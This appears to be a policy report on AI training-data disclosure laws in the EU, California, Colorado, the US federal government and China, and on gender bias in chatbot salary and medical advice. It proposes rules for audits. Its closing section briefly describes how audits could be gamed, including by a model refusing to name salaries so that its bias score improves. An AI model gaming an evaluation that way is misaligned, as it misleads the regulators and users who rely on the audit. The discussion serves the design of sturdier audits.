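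Several companies published their summaries just before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the deadline. Shortly before the deadline, Maynard (*What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*) counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative and SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source project.

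Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not yet used the template. Maynard attributes this mostly to the extra time the law allows for older models. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's flagship at the time, Claude Fable 5, was new enough to need a summary immediately. All three companies have since published some summaries.

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries by 7 August, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The running count in the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80 by early December. The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none.

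One of the 46 is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the largest gender gap in the salary audit by Born and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the smallest gap, came out in 2024, so Meta has until August 2027 to describe its training data. Readers have little information to compare if they want to know whether the two models' training data could explain the difference.

The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and some of the summaries may exist. No central register exists, so each provider chooses where to publish. The lab found OpenAI's summaries through a general help page about the AI Act rather than through each model's documentation.

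The Commission has begun to enforce the rule. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the recipients included developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

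These questions covered copyright and security but not bias. The AI Office has also opened a complaints tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models. A deployer that can't judge a model's training data from its summary could presumably complain there. Critics within the EU have faulted the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement, as Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

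### What the grades measure

Blankvoort and colleagues, from the AI Accountability Lab and Mozilla, graded the summaries with 242 checks, such as whether the provider had given its name and contact details. Each check scores 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if missing or unclear. More important checks carry more weight. For example, a score of 0.5 on a check with a weight of 3 and a score of 1 on a check with a weight of 1 earn 2.5 points out of 4, or 62.5%.

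The checks grade transparency on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and usefulness on accessibility and comprehension. Of the first five documents the team assessed, the one for Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33.3% and 24.5%, though Microsoft had not labelled it as an AI Act summary. In answer to a question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

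These are some of the grades in December 2026, by which time the lab had evaluated 64 summaries:

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
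| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Small and openly developed models mostly get higher grades for disclosure than the models behind popular chatbots. The companies with the lower grades are far richer, so limited resources are a poor excuse for a vague summary.

A summary can get a good grade even if a reader learns little about the data from it. Bria AI trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed material, and the template requires very little information about such material. Its summary scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections and 87% overall. None of the six criteria measures whether a reader could work out who is represented in the data. SpeakLeash volunteered some detail that would help with this, reporting that the data for its Bielik model included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian,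 two regional languages of Poland. The Bielik summary still got only a C+ for usefulness, with its lowest marks in the sections on scraped websites and data processing.

The percentages are also less exact than they look. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores. SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness average about 70%, but the paper gives an overall score of 86%. Nobody audits the answers, as Maynard points out, so a provider that wrongly ticked "no" for user data could still score well.

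The specific complaints may be more informative than the grades. As of August, no provider had named the websites it scraped, even though the template requires a list of them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated editions, so a researcher couldn't download the same pages.

The lab gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Anthropic's summary names no scraped sites. This is a serious omission for Reddit's lawyers, but it is less clear that it matters for predicting bias, because Yahia and colleagues found that removing Reddit from a model's training text made no clear difference to the model's overall scores.

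Developers are secretive about more than their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores them out of 100 on how openly they describe their models and practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although changes in the companies and practices covered may account for part of the fall. Training data remained among the most opaque subjects. Companies were more willing to publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, though often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them.

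### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long and covers all of the company's systems. It lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data as sources. The datasets contain "trillions of tokens" and may include copyrighted works and personal information.

The summary contains almost no information about who is represented in the data. It describes the data as "diverse" but does not mention any language, country, age group or website, or indicate how much of the text women wrote. It also does not describe the human trainers, whose preferences help determine which answers the finished assistant gives.

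OpenAI's summary is no more informative about how people appear in the text. California requires developers to state the purpose of any data cleaning, and OpenAI says it processes the data to improve its models' "performance and accuracy". That description doesn't show whether OpenAI removes racist text, for example, or balances the genders in stories about engineers. The summary refers readers to OpenAI's system cards for more information, but not all of them cover bias.

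The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected many other developers to base their disclosures on those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is more orderly, with numbered headings that show which question each answer addresses. But its description of its sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary" datasets is about as general as OpenAI's.

OpenAI discloses more under the EU template. Its seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as multilingual, with "strong English coverage" and substantial material in the EU's official languages. It also states that OpenAI generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The new model could learn stereotypes from these older ones. Outsiders can test the older models but can't see the text those models produced for training.

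In other places, the summary replaces the required facts with general descriptions. OpenAI should list the domain names it scraped most, but it lists kinds of site, such as academic repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't specify the edition. The template has "yes" and "no" boxes for whether the company has licensed data from copyright owners, and OpenAI added a third, "other".

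On demographics, OpenAI writes that it aims for broad "topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage" in the data. This states an aim without any measurement, so it would be just as true if nearly every engineer in the data were a man.

The two documents also give dates that are hard to reconcile. According to the California summary, OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018. The EU summary lists the company's web crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, although OpenAI was founded in 2015. The 2013 date may refer to when someone else first archived the pages, but neither document explains it.

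### Is a list of contents enough?

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that a fuller list would still leave out the reasons for a developer's choices. For example, web crawlers can't visit every page, so someone has to decide which ones they visit first. Orr cites research suggesting that these decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites that belong to institutions. A list of the sites a crawler visited would not reveal the rule that made it skip the others.

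He also objects that developers put datasets together through a series of improvised decisions, then document them as an orderly plan. Readers then can't tell where the developer could have chosen differently, so they have nothing specific to challenge. Companies have an incentive to keep those choices hidden while copyright owners are suing them. xAI is still fighting California's law in court.

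The experiments on training text partly support Orr. Filtering for quality mostly raised bias scores in the study by Yahia and colleagues, while removing toxic sentences lowered them in the study by Trhlik and colleagues. A developer that used either filter could truthfully report that it had filtered its web text, but readers would have a better idea of the likely effect on bias if they also knew what the filter was for.

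But a stated reason can be as vague as a list. California already requires developers to give a reason for any data cleaning, and OpenAI gave "performance and accuracy." Even a sincere reason may not predict the result. Trhlik and colleagues found that rewriting toxic sentences politely barely reduced bias.

Even basic facts about training data seem worth publishing. The Commission argues that they let researchers assess a model's limitations and help people understand how companies use their data. Maynard found the question about user data especially informative, because OpenAI and Meta answered "yes" while the open European projects answered "no". Someone who asks ChatGPT about a medical problem might use OpenAI's answer to decide whether to opt out of training. Competitors and business customers can learn whether a developer trained its model on another model's output.

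The benefit to researchers depends on whether they can obtain the data. The summaries for Apertus and SmolLM3 scored between 96% and 100% for transparency about public datasets. If a summary names a dataset and links to it, a researcher could measure which groups appear with which occupations, and then test whether the model's advice follows the same pattern. Researchers cannot do this when a summary gives only a category such as "community and general-interest sites".

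An ordinary user of an advisory model gains much less. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares data disclosures to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A shopper who sees that a drink contains 40 grams of sugar can choose another one, but a user who learns that a chatbot was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including Common Crawl, still doesn't know whether to trust the salary it suggests. She wouldn't learn much by comparing models either, because SmolLM3, a small open model, and GPT-5.5 are both in the top band for training data size.

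## Which laws require bias testing or mitigation, and do they cover advice?

The EU's training data summary doesn't require a developer to check whether its model suggests lower salaries to women. Other laws require companies to look for bias and reduce it, but legislators mostly wrote them for software that helps an employer, a lender or a hospital make decisions about someone. It is often doubtful that these laws apply when that person asks a chatbot for advice.

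### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the AI Act contains the EU's main duty to look for bias in training data. It applies only to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Under the current wording, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of such a system must:

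- examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases
- identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and work out how to address them
- use data that is relevant and "sufficiently representative", including of the groups on whom the system will be used.

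Suppose a company trains a CV-ranking tool on ten years of hiring by engineering firms, and 90% of those hired were men. The company would have to notice the imbalance, consider whether it could lead to discrimination, and address it. The law doesn't prescribe a remedy, so the company could, for example, add data or hide applicants' names.

Article 10 covers data, which can be a poor guide to what a model does, as the experiments on training text showed. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test the high-risk system itself before selling it, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and to reduce risks to fundamental rights to an acceptable level. For the CV tool, the provider might require that interview rates for men and women with identical CVs differ by no more than two percentage points. The Act gives no figure, but a provider that chose ten points would have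 to justify that choice to a regulator.

Companies that build a hiring tool on another developer's language model can examine the examples they used to adapt the model for bias, but it is unclear how they could examine the text it originally learned from. They have never seen that text, and the developer's public summary is unlikely to help much. The output tests therefore matter more for these companies.

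### The duties start in December 2027

Article 10 does not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but a few days before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

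According to the regulation's preamble, the delay was due to unfinished technical standards and member states that were slow to set up their supervisory bodies. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one standard, on quality management. Providers still have no official standard for how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

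Even after the duties start, the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company may need to know users' ethnicity to check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently. EU data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity and other "special categories of personal data", which include religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex, age or income.

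The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use this data to find and correct bias. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added, extends that permission to deployers and to the providers of other AI systems and models, including general chatbots. The use must be "strictly necessary", and the company must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
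- protect the data and limit who can see it
- keep it from other parties
- delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner
- record why it needed the data.

In January 2026, while the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities recommended limiting such uses to what is strictly necessary and clearly defining their scope, according to the National Law Review.

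For advisory models, Article 4a is only a permission. The text states that extending it to other systems creates no obligation to look for bias. Most of the audits described so far don't need this permission. Born and colleagues invented their job candidates, so they had no real person's ethnicity or health data to protect. Because invented users work so well for this purpose, a company would struggle to show that it needed real ones.

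The permission would be more useful for testing whether a model reacts to the way real people write. Kearney and colleagues could test this because participants in a research project had stated their ethnicity and religion. A chatbot company that wanted to repeat the test on its own users would have to ask them for the same information, and the ban on sharing the data could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor.

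### The recruiter's tool and the applicant's coach

Annex III lists systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons". This clearly covers a program that ranks applicants for an employer. It is less clear whether it covers a program that coaches an applicant, because the program's advice can also affect who gets the job and on what terms.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) come close to settling the matter. They contain dozens of examples, and the European Commission also publishes these online. Several involve people looking for work:

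| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | Yes |
| Helps an employment agency's staff match jobseekers with vacancies | Yes |
| Chooses which social media users see a job advertisement | Yes |
| Recommends changes to an applicant's CV, at the applicant's request | No |
| Ranks vacancies for an applicant, at the applicant's request | No |

The Commission accepts that the last two systems may indirectly affect whether the applicant gets the job. It excludes them because the applicant, rather than the employer, starts and controls the process, which is outside the selection procedure. A salary coach fits this description almost exactly, since the applicant uses it for herself and the employer may never know.

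The exclusion makes sense if the law is meant to protect applicants from employers. The Commission justifies the recruitment category partly by the imbalance of power between recruiters and candidates, and a tool that coaches candidates should reduce that imbalance. Treating every CV helper as high-risk would also require heavy paperwork for tools that are mostly harmless.

But the Commission's reason for including job advertisements also applies to advice. It argues that targeted advertisements determine who hears about a vacancy and who is encouraged to apply. A chatbot that steers women away from engineering jobs has the same effect. The agency example is even closer, because two systems could recommend the same vacancies to the same woman, but only the one used by the agency's staff would be high-risk. Her control over the process does little to protect her from a bias she can't see.

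The same reasoning leaves out most other advice. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not systems that tell them how to invest their savings. Health advice could be covered another way, since software sold as a medical device can be high-risk if it needs an outside safety assessment. A general chatbot would probably not be high-risk on this basis if its provider doesn't present it as a medical product.

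### Could ChatGPT be high-risk anyway?

According to DLA Piper (2026), companies regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk, because they can be used for almost anything. Classification depends on the uses the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, terms of service and marketing. The draft guidelines treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as suitable for everything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertisements show a recruiter sorting CVs.

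A general chatbot could therefore become high-risk because recruiters might use it, even though coaching applicants would not make it high-risk. This might incidentally help applicants if the provider reduced a bias in the whole model to comply. It might also do nothing for them, because Article 10 requires data practices appropriate to the system's intended purpose, so the provider would concentrate on ranking CVs. The hiring experiments found bias in favour of women, whereas the salary audits found bias against them.

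A provider could also avoid the classification by clearly and consistently excluding recruitment from the permitted uses. Its chatbot could then still coach applicants without the provider having a duty to test that advice for bias.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

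### Colorado drops its duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI discrimination in May 2024. It required developers and deployers of AI systems used in consequential decisions to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and check it for discrimination.

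The duties were due to start in February 2026, but the legislature delayed them to 30 June. In April, the AI company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis approved a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and so does its clause repealing the old law. Read literally, the act left the old duties in place for the second half of 2026, although the legislature had already decided to abandon them.

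The replacement contains no duty to test for bias or to reduce it. A deployer that uses software to "materially influence" a consequential decision must instead:

- tell people beforehand that it uses the software
- explain the decision and the software's role within 30 days if the outcome is bad for the person
- let that person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision
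- keep records for at least three years.

Developers must describe to deployers the categories of training data, as far as they know them, and the system's known limitations and harmful uses. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would take 40% of one employee's time.

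Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* notes that businesses had criticised the 2024 law for its broad risk management and impact assessment duties. A company with 50 or more employees that bought a hiring tool would have had to assess a system it didn't build and might not understand. The Trump administration objected that a company afraid of liability for unequal results might make its model give false answers. Supporters of the change can also point out that the new act expressly preserves Colorado's anti-discrimination law. The act divides liability between developers and deployers according to fault, and voids contracts that would shift liability for discriminatory decisions to the other party.

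The case for the old duties is that a rejected applicant can't detect a pattern of bias from her own rejection. She learns from the new notice that software helped to reject her, and she can correct a wrong date on her CV. But if the software rejects women more often than men with the same qualifications, she won't find out. Detecting that requires comparing many applicants, and the new act doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so. The critics of the change seem to be right about this, whatever the faults of the old law's paperwork.

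### Does advice "materially influence" a decision?

On first reading, Colorado's definitions seem to cover advice. The act applies to technology whose output helps to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Output materially influences a consequential decision if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, and the act mentions "recommending" as one way of doing so.

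Take the chatbot that suggested a salary of $280,000 to a female medical specialist in Denver and $400,000 to a man. If she asks a hospital for $280,000 and it agrees, the hospital has made a consequential decision, because it has set her pay. The chatbot's suggestion affected the outcome, since she would otherwise have asked for more.

On a broad reading, that is enough. On a narrower reading, the factor in the hospital's decision was her request, and the hospital never used the chatbot's output. The rest of the act fits the narrower reading much better. The duty to explain a decision falls on the deployer of the software, but the hospital didn't deploy the chatbot, and the company that did doesn't know what the hospital decided. There is also no obvious bad outcome to explain, because she got what she asked for.

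One could argue instead that the relevant decision was her own choice of how much to request, since the act covers decisions "made about a consumer" and doesn't require someone else to make them. But it would be strange to offer her a human review of her own decision.

The act also excludes technology, such as chatbots, that answers consumers' questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language. The exclusion applies only if the technology is not marketed, configured or intended for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in one. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) had proposed nearly the same wording.

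A general chatbot can meet both conditions with a suitable policy. A product sold as a salary negotiation coach has a weaker claim to the exclusion, because its marketing is all about pay. Even without the exclusion, however, the act would cover the coach only if its advice counted as materially influencing the employer's decision.

The 2024 law had a similar exclusion, but that exclusion required a policy against generating discriminatory or harmful content. The new condition is about where people use the output, so a provider can meet it without any rule about what the chatbot tells women and men.

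The attorney general may issue rules, with examples, on what "materially influence" means, and these could settle whether it includes advice. Even a rule that included advice would add little for the specialist in Denver, because she would be entitled to a notice that she was using AI, which she already knew.

### Federal policy in the United States

No general federal law requires developers to test language models for bias against users. In President Trump's 2025 executive orders, "bias" mainly means political bias.

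The order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology developers should not build into a model's answers. The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

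The order applies to what the government buys, so it doesn't regulate the chatbots people use at home. Developers might still change their public models if they sell the same ones to agencies. The effect on an advice gap is hard to predict. A model that suggests less money to a woman only because of her sex is hardly neutral, and correcting it would seem consistent with the order. But a developer might be wary of a remedy such as gender-swapped training text, because an agency might regard it as manipulating how the model represents men and women.

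A second order, on 11 December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considers too burdensome. It singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as a law that might force models to produce false results. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override such state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

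The objection about false results is serious for forecasts of what women are paid, but it is much weaker against correcting a salary target, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

### Decision tools in hospitals

US health care has a more specific rule. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including those run by most hospitals. A 2024 regulation bars these organisations from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Since 1 May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the regulation's protections for gender identity, but the duties on decision tools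 remained.

This rule requires correcting bias in recommendations as well as final decisions, so it would cover a language model that advises a hospital's doctors on whom to scan. The hospital doesn't have to run a counterfactual audit, though doing so would be an obvious way to show reasonable effort.

The rule is awkward to apply to language models. The drafters had in mind formulas with a field for race, such as older equations for kidney function. A model that reads a patient's notes has no such field, but it can find her ethnicity in the text or infer it from her name. A hospital could argue that race is not an input to the tool, even though Omar and colleagues found that labels like these changed the models' recommendations.

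The rule binds the hospital, not the developer. It may well apply if a hospital puts a symptom checker on its website and uses the answers to direct patients to care. It doesn't apply when the same patient types the same symptoms into ChatGPT at home, because no hospital is involved.

### China's rules cover chatbots directly

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, whether those services make decisions or give advice. When providers choose training data, build the model and run the service, they must take effective measures to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health.

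In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that sets numerical thresholds for this, and a national standard that builds on it took effect in November 2025. Providers must sample each source of training data before using it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, which includes discriminatory material. They must also test the finished model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators rely on it when they review public chatbots before launch.

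On paper, this is the only one of these regimes that requires data checks, output tests and correction for an ordinary chatbot. But the tests are poorly suited to detecting biased advice, because a reviewer checks each answer separately for discriminatory content. Advice telling a woman to "ask for 280,000" would pass, even if the model gives a man a higher figure.

A single pass mark for many risks can also hide a weakness in one of them. Political content is a large part of the test, alongside discrimination, commercial violations and other harms. If 200 of 1,000 questions were about discrimination, a model could fail 90 of those, pass all the others and score 91%. A legal duty to prevent discrimination doesn't guarantee equal advice either. Liu and colleagues found that three Chinese models recommended transferring uninsured patients more often, though insurance status is not on China's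 list of characteristics.

### Ordinary discrimination law

Older discrimination laws might cover some of the advice that AI laws miss. EU law prohibits sex and race discrimination in the supply of goods and services, and many US states have similar rules for businesses open to the public. A woman who pays for a career coach and gets worse advice than a man has arguably received a worse service because of her sex.

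Someone bringing a claim like this would first have to discover the difference between answers, then show that it was more than random variation, and perhaps also that it cost them money. The law might not cover a free chatbot in the same way as a paid one. Unlike Article 10, these laws mostly apply after the harm, when someone complains, and do not require a developer to run any particular test.

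### The laws compared

"Partly" in this table means that the law covers some cases or leaves the method open.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Data checks | Output tests | Correction | Reaches advice to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 10 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely; draft guidelines exclude tools that applicants use themselves |
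| EU AI Act, Article 4a (in force) | Nobody; it permits the use of sensitive data | No | No | No | Yes, as a permission |
| Colorado's 2024 act (replacement takes effect January 2027) | Developers and deployers of systems used in consequential decisions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Probably not |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | The same groups | No | No | No | Probably not |
| US order on neutral AI (July 2025) | Federal agencies, and companies that sell to them | No | No | Partly, for ideological bias | Only through models that agencies buy |
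| US order on state AI laws (December 2025) | Federal agencies | No | No | No | No |
| US health care rule under Section 1557 (duties since May 2025) | Hospitals and others that receive federal health money | No | Partly | Yes | Only if a covered organisation provides the tool |
| China's Interim Measures and standard (in force) | Providers of generative AI to the public | Yes | Yes, one answer at a time | Yes | Yes |

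## What could a disclosure rule for advisory models require?

None of the laws compared above makes a developer publish how its model's salary advice differs between men and women. A rule for advisory models could require seven things: the sources of the training text, the associations in it, the post-training data, audit results, any bias mitigation, new tests after updates, and access for outside auditors.

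The provider would have to describe the pre-training text, since nobody else has it. The deployer would run the audits, because its system prompt and stored user profiles can change the advice. A company that develops a model and runs a chatbot on it would do both.

### Earlier forms of disclosure

Researchers proposed similar documents in 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet explains why a dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and which uses it suits. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed "data statements" for language data, which also describe the people who wrote the text and those who labelled it.

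Both forms work best when a dataset's makers know it well. A developer could describe its 30 raters, or the people in a few thousand coaching conversations, but it can't report the age and ethnicity of everyone who wrote a trillion words of web text.

A US health rule later required answers to some of these questions. Since January 2025, federally certified health record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give its users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the use of specific demographic data and says users must get the information in plain language.

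In October 2026, the health department's technology office issued a final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that ends the requirement by removing the source attributes from 28 December. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that other federal rules cover the safety of algorithms. The government expects the whole rule, which also drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, to save $1.55 billion.

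Most people who commented on the change opposed it. Some said the main readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, not clinicians at the bedside. That seems a good answer to the office's first argument. But someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no such staff to read a long document. A rule for advisory models would therefore need a sentence or two for users, plus the full details for researchers, journalists, regulators and companies that buy these products.

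### Sources by type, language and period

The rule could require developers to disclose what share of a model's training text comes from each type of source, language and period. The periods should reflect when people wrote the text, which the EU and California summaries don't have to include. Researchers could use these figures to decide what to test. For example, if only 0.1% of a model's training text is in Hindi, its advice in Hindi deserves a separate audit.

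Developers choose the mix of sources before training, so they should know each source's share. Dates are harder to report because many web pages don't have reliable ones, so the form would need an "unknown" box. A developer could conceal a lot by using a broad category such as "web pages" or by leaving a source out. In a copyright case, Meta listed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data, and the judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs could challenge Meta's list in court, which someone reading a public summary can't do.

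### Associations between groups and roles

A developer could also publish how strongly its training text links men and women to a fixed list of words, such as 200 occupations and the terms people negotiate at work. The difference in PMI described earlier would be a sufficient measure. Thaler and colleagues needed only a sample of the text for each occupation, so this would be little work for a company that trains on trillions of words.

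This item would reveal less to competitors than a list of sources. They would learn that the training text links nurses to women, but not which websites the text came from. Researchers could check whether models trained on more stereotyped text give more stereotyped advice, which nobody has yet shown for commercial chatbots.

The developer could improve its numbers by adding gender-swapped copies of sentences that contain the listed words, without addressing other stereotypes. A regulator could prevent this by choosing half of the words after training ends. Ethnicity would be harder to measure than gender because writers seldom state it, and words like "black" can also refer to a colour.

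### Post-training data and instructions to raters

The earlier experiments suggest that post-training can greatly change how a model writes about men and women, so the rule should cover the example conversations, the raters and the instructions they received. Some developers use another model as a rater, and the rule should cover that model's instructions too.

Suppose a company tells raters to prefer "advice that suits the user's likely circumstances". This considerate-sounding instruction could lead raters to reward an answer that brings up childcare to a woman who never mentioned children. People without technical knowledge can see the problem by reading the instruction.

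Publishing instructions takes almost no staff time. Companies may still resist because their post-training methods help distinguish their products from competitors'. They could also publish a bland guideline and keep the real guidance in private examples. An outside auditor could catch this by comparing the guideline with a random sample of answers raters preferred.

### Audit results for each kind of advice

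A user who wants to know whether a model gives women different salary advice needs the result of a counterfactual audit. The rule could require an audit for each kind of advice the product gives, such as pay, other employment terms, investments and how soon to see a doctor. Each audit should include a user whose identity is not stated. Medical audits should also compare the model's answers with doctors' judgement.

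Journalists could use the results to compare products, and a bank or employer could use them to choose a model. The results would also help a woman bringing a discrimination claim, who would otherwise have to find the pattern herself.

The audit has to be large enough to detect the gap. The number of answers needed for each group is

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\times SD^2}{\text{gap}^2}$$

*SD* is the standard deviation of the suggested salaries. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size. If the standard deviation is $10,000, the required numbers are:

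| Gap to detect | Answers per group |
|---|---|
| $500 | 6,272 |
| $1,000 | 1,568 |
| $2,000 | 392 |
| $5,000 | 63 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many answers. At two cents an answer, an invented but plausible price, detecting a $1,000 gap between men and women in one job would cost about $63. Testing fifty jobs would cost about $3,100. Medical audits would cost much more because doctors have to agree on the right answers.

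The formula assumes that the two groups' answers are independent. If the auditor sends the same varied requests for both groups and compares the answers in pairs, differences between the requests cancel out. If those differences account for half of the variance, 784 pairs are enough. The requests do have to vary, because 1,568 answers about one marketing job don't show how the model answers requests about nurses.

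A company could exploit a badly written rule by testing too little. With 100 answers per group, it would miss a real $1,000 gap about nine times in ten, and could then truthfully report "no significant difference". The rule should require a 95% confidence interval, and let a company claim that its gap is below $1,000 only if the whole interval is within $1,000 of zero. The interval extends about $2,800 either side of the result with 100 answers per group, which is too wide to support the claim, and $700 with 1,568. A company whose model had no gap would need about 2,100 answers per group for an 80% chance of being allowed to make the claim.

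Companies could also choose very detailed requests, which seem to reduce gender gaps, or train the model on the published test questions. A regulator could keep some questions secret. The form should also count refusals, because otherwise a model could improve its score by declining to name a salary whenever a user mentions her gender.

### Mitigation and its side effects

A company that has tried to reduce a gap should say what it did and give audit results from before and after. It should also report on groups the remedy did not target, because Chand and colleagues found that remedies often made other biases worse.

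Other developers might benefit most from this item, because they could copy what worked. The company that paid for the experiment would gain only a better reputation. It might be tempted to compare its finished product with an unusually bad early version, so the "before" figures should come from the version the public was using. The extra audit roughly doubles the cost of testing.

### Retesting after updates

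An audit describes one version of a product, and the advice can change when the provider replaces the model or the deployer edits the system prompt. California's data law requires a new summary after a substantial update, which can include retraining or fine-tuning. A new paragraph in a system prompt might not count as a substantial update, although it could affect the advice more than retraining or fine-tuning would.

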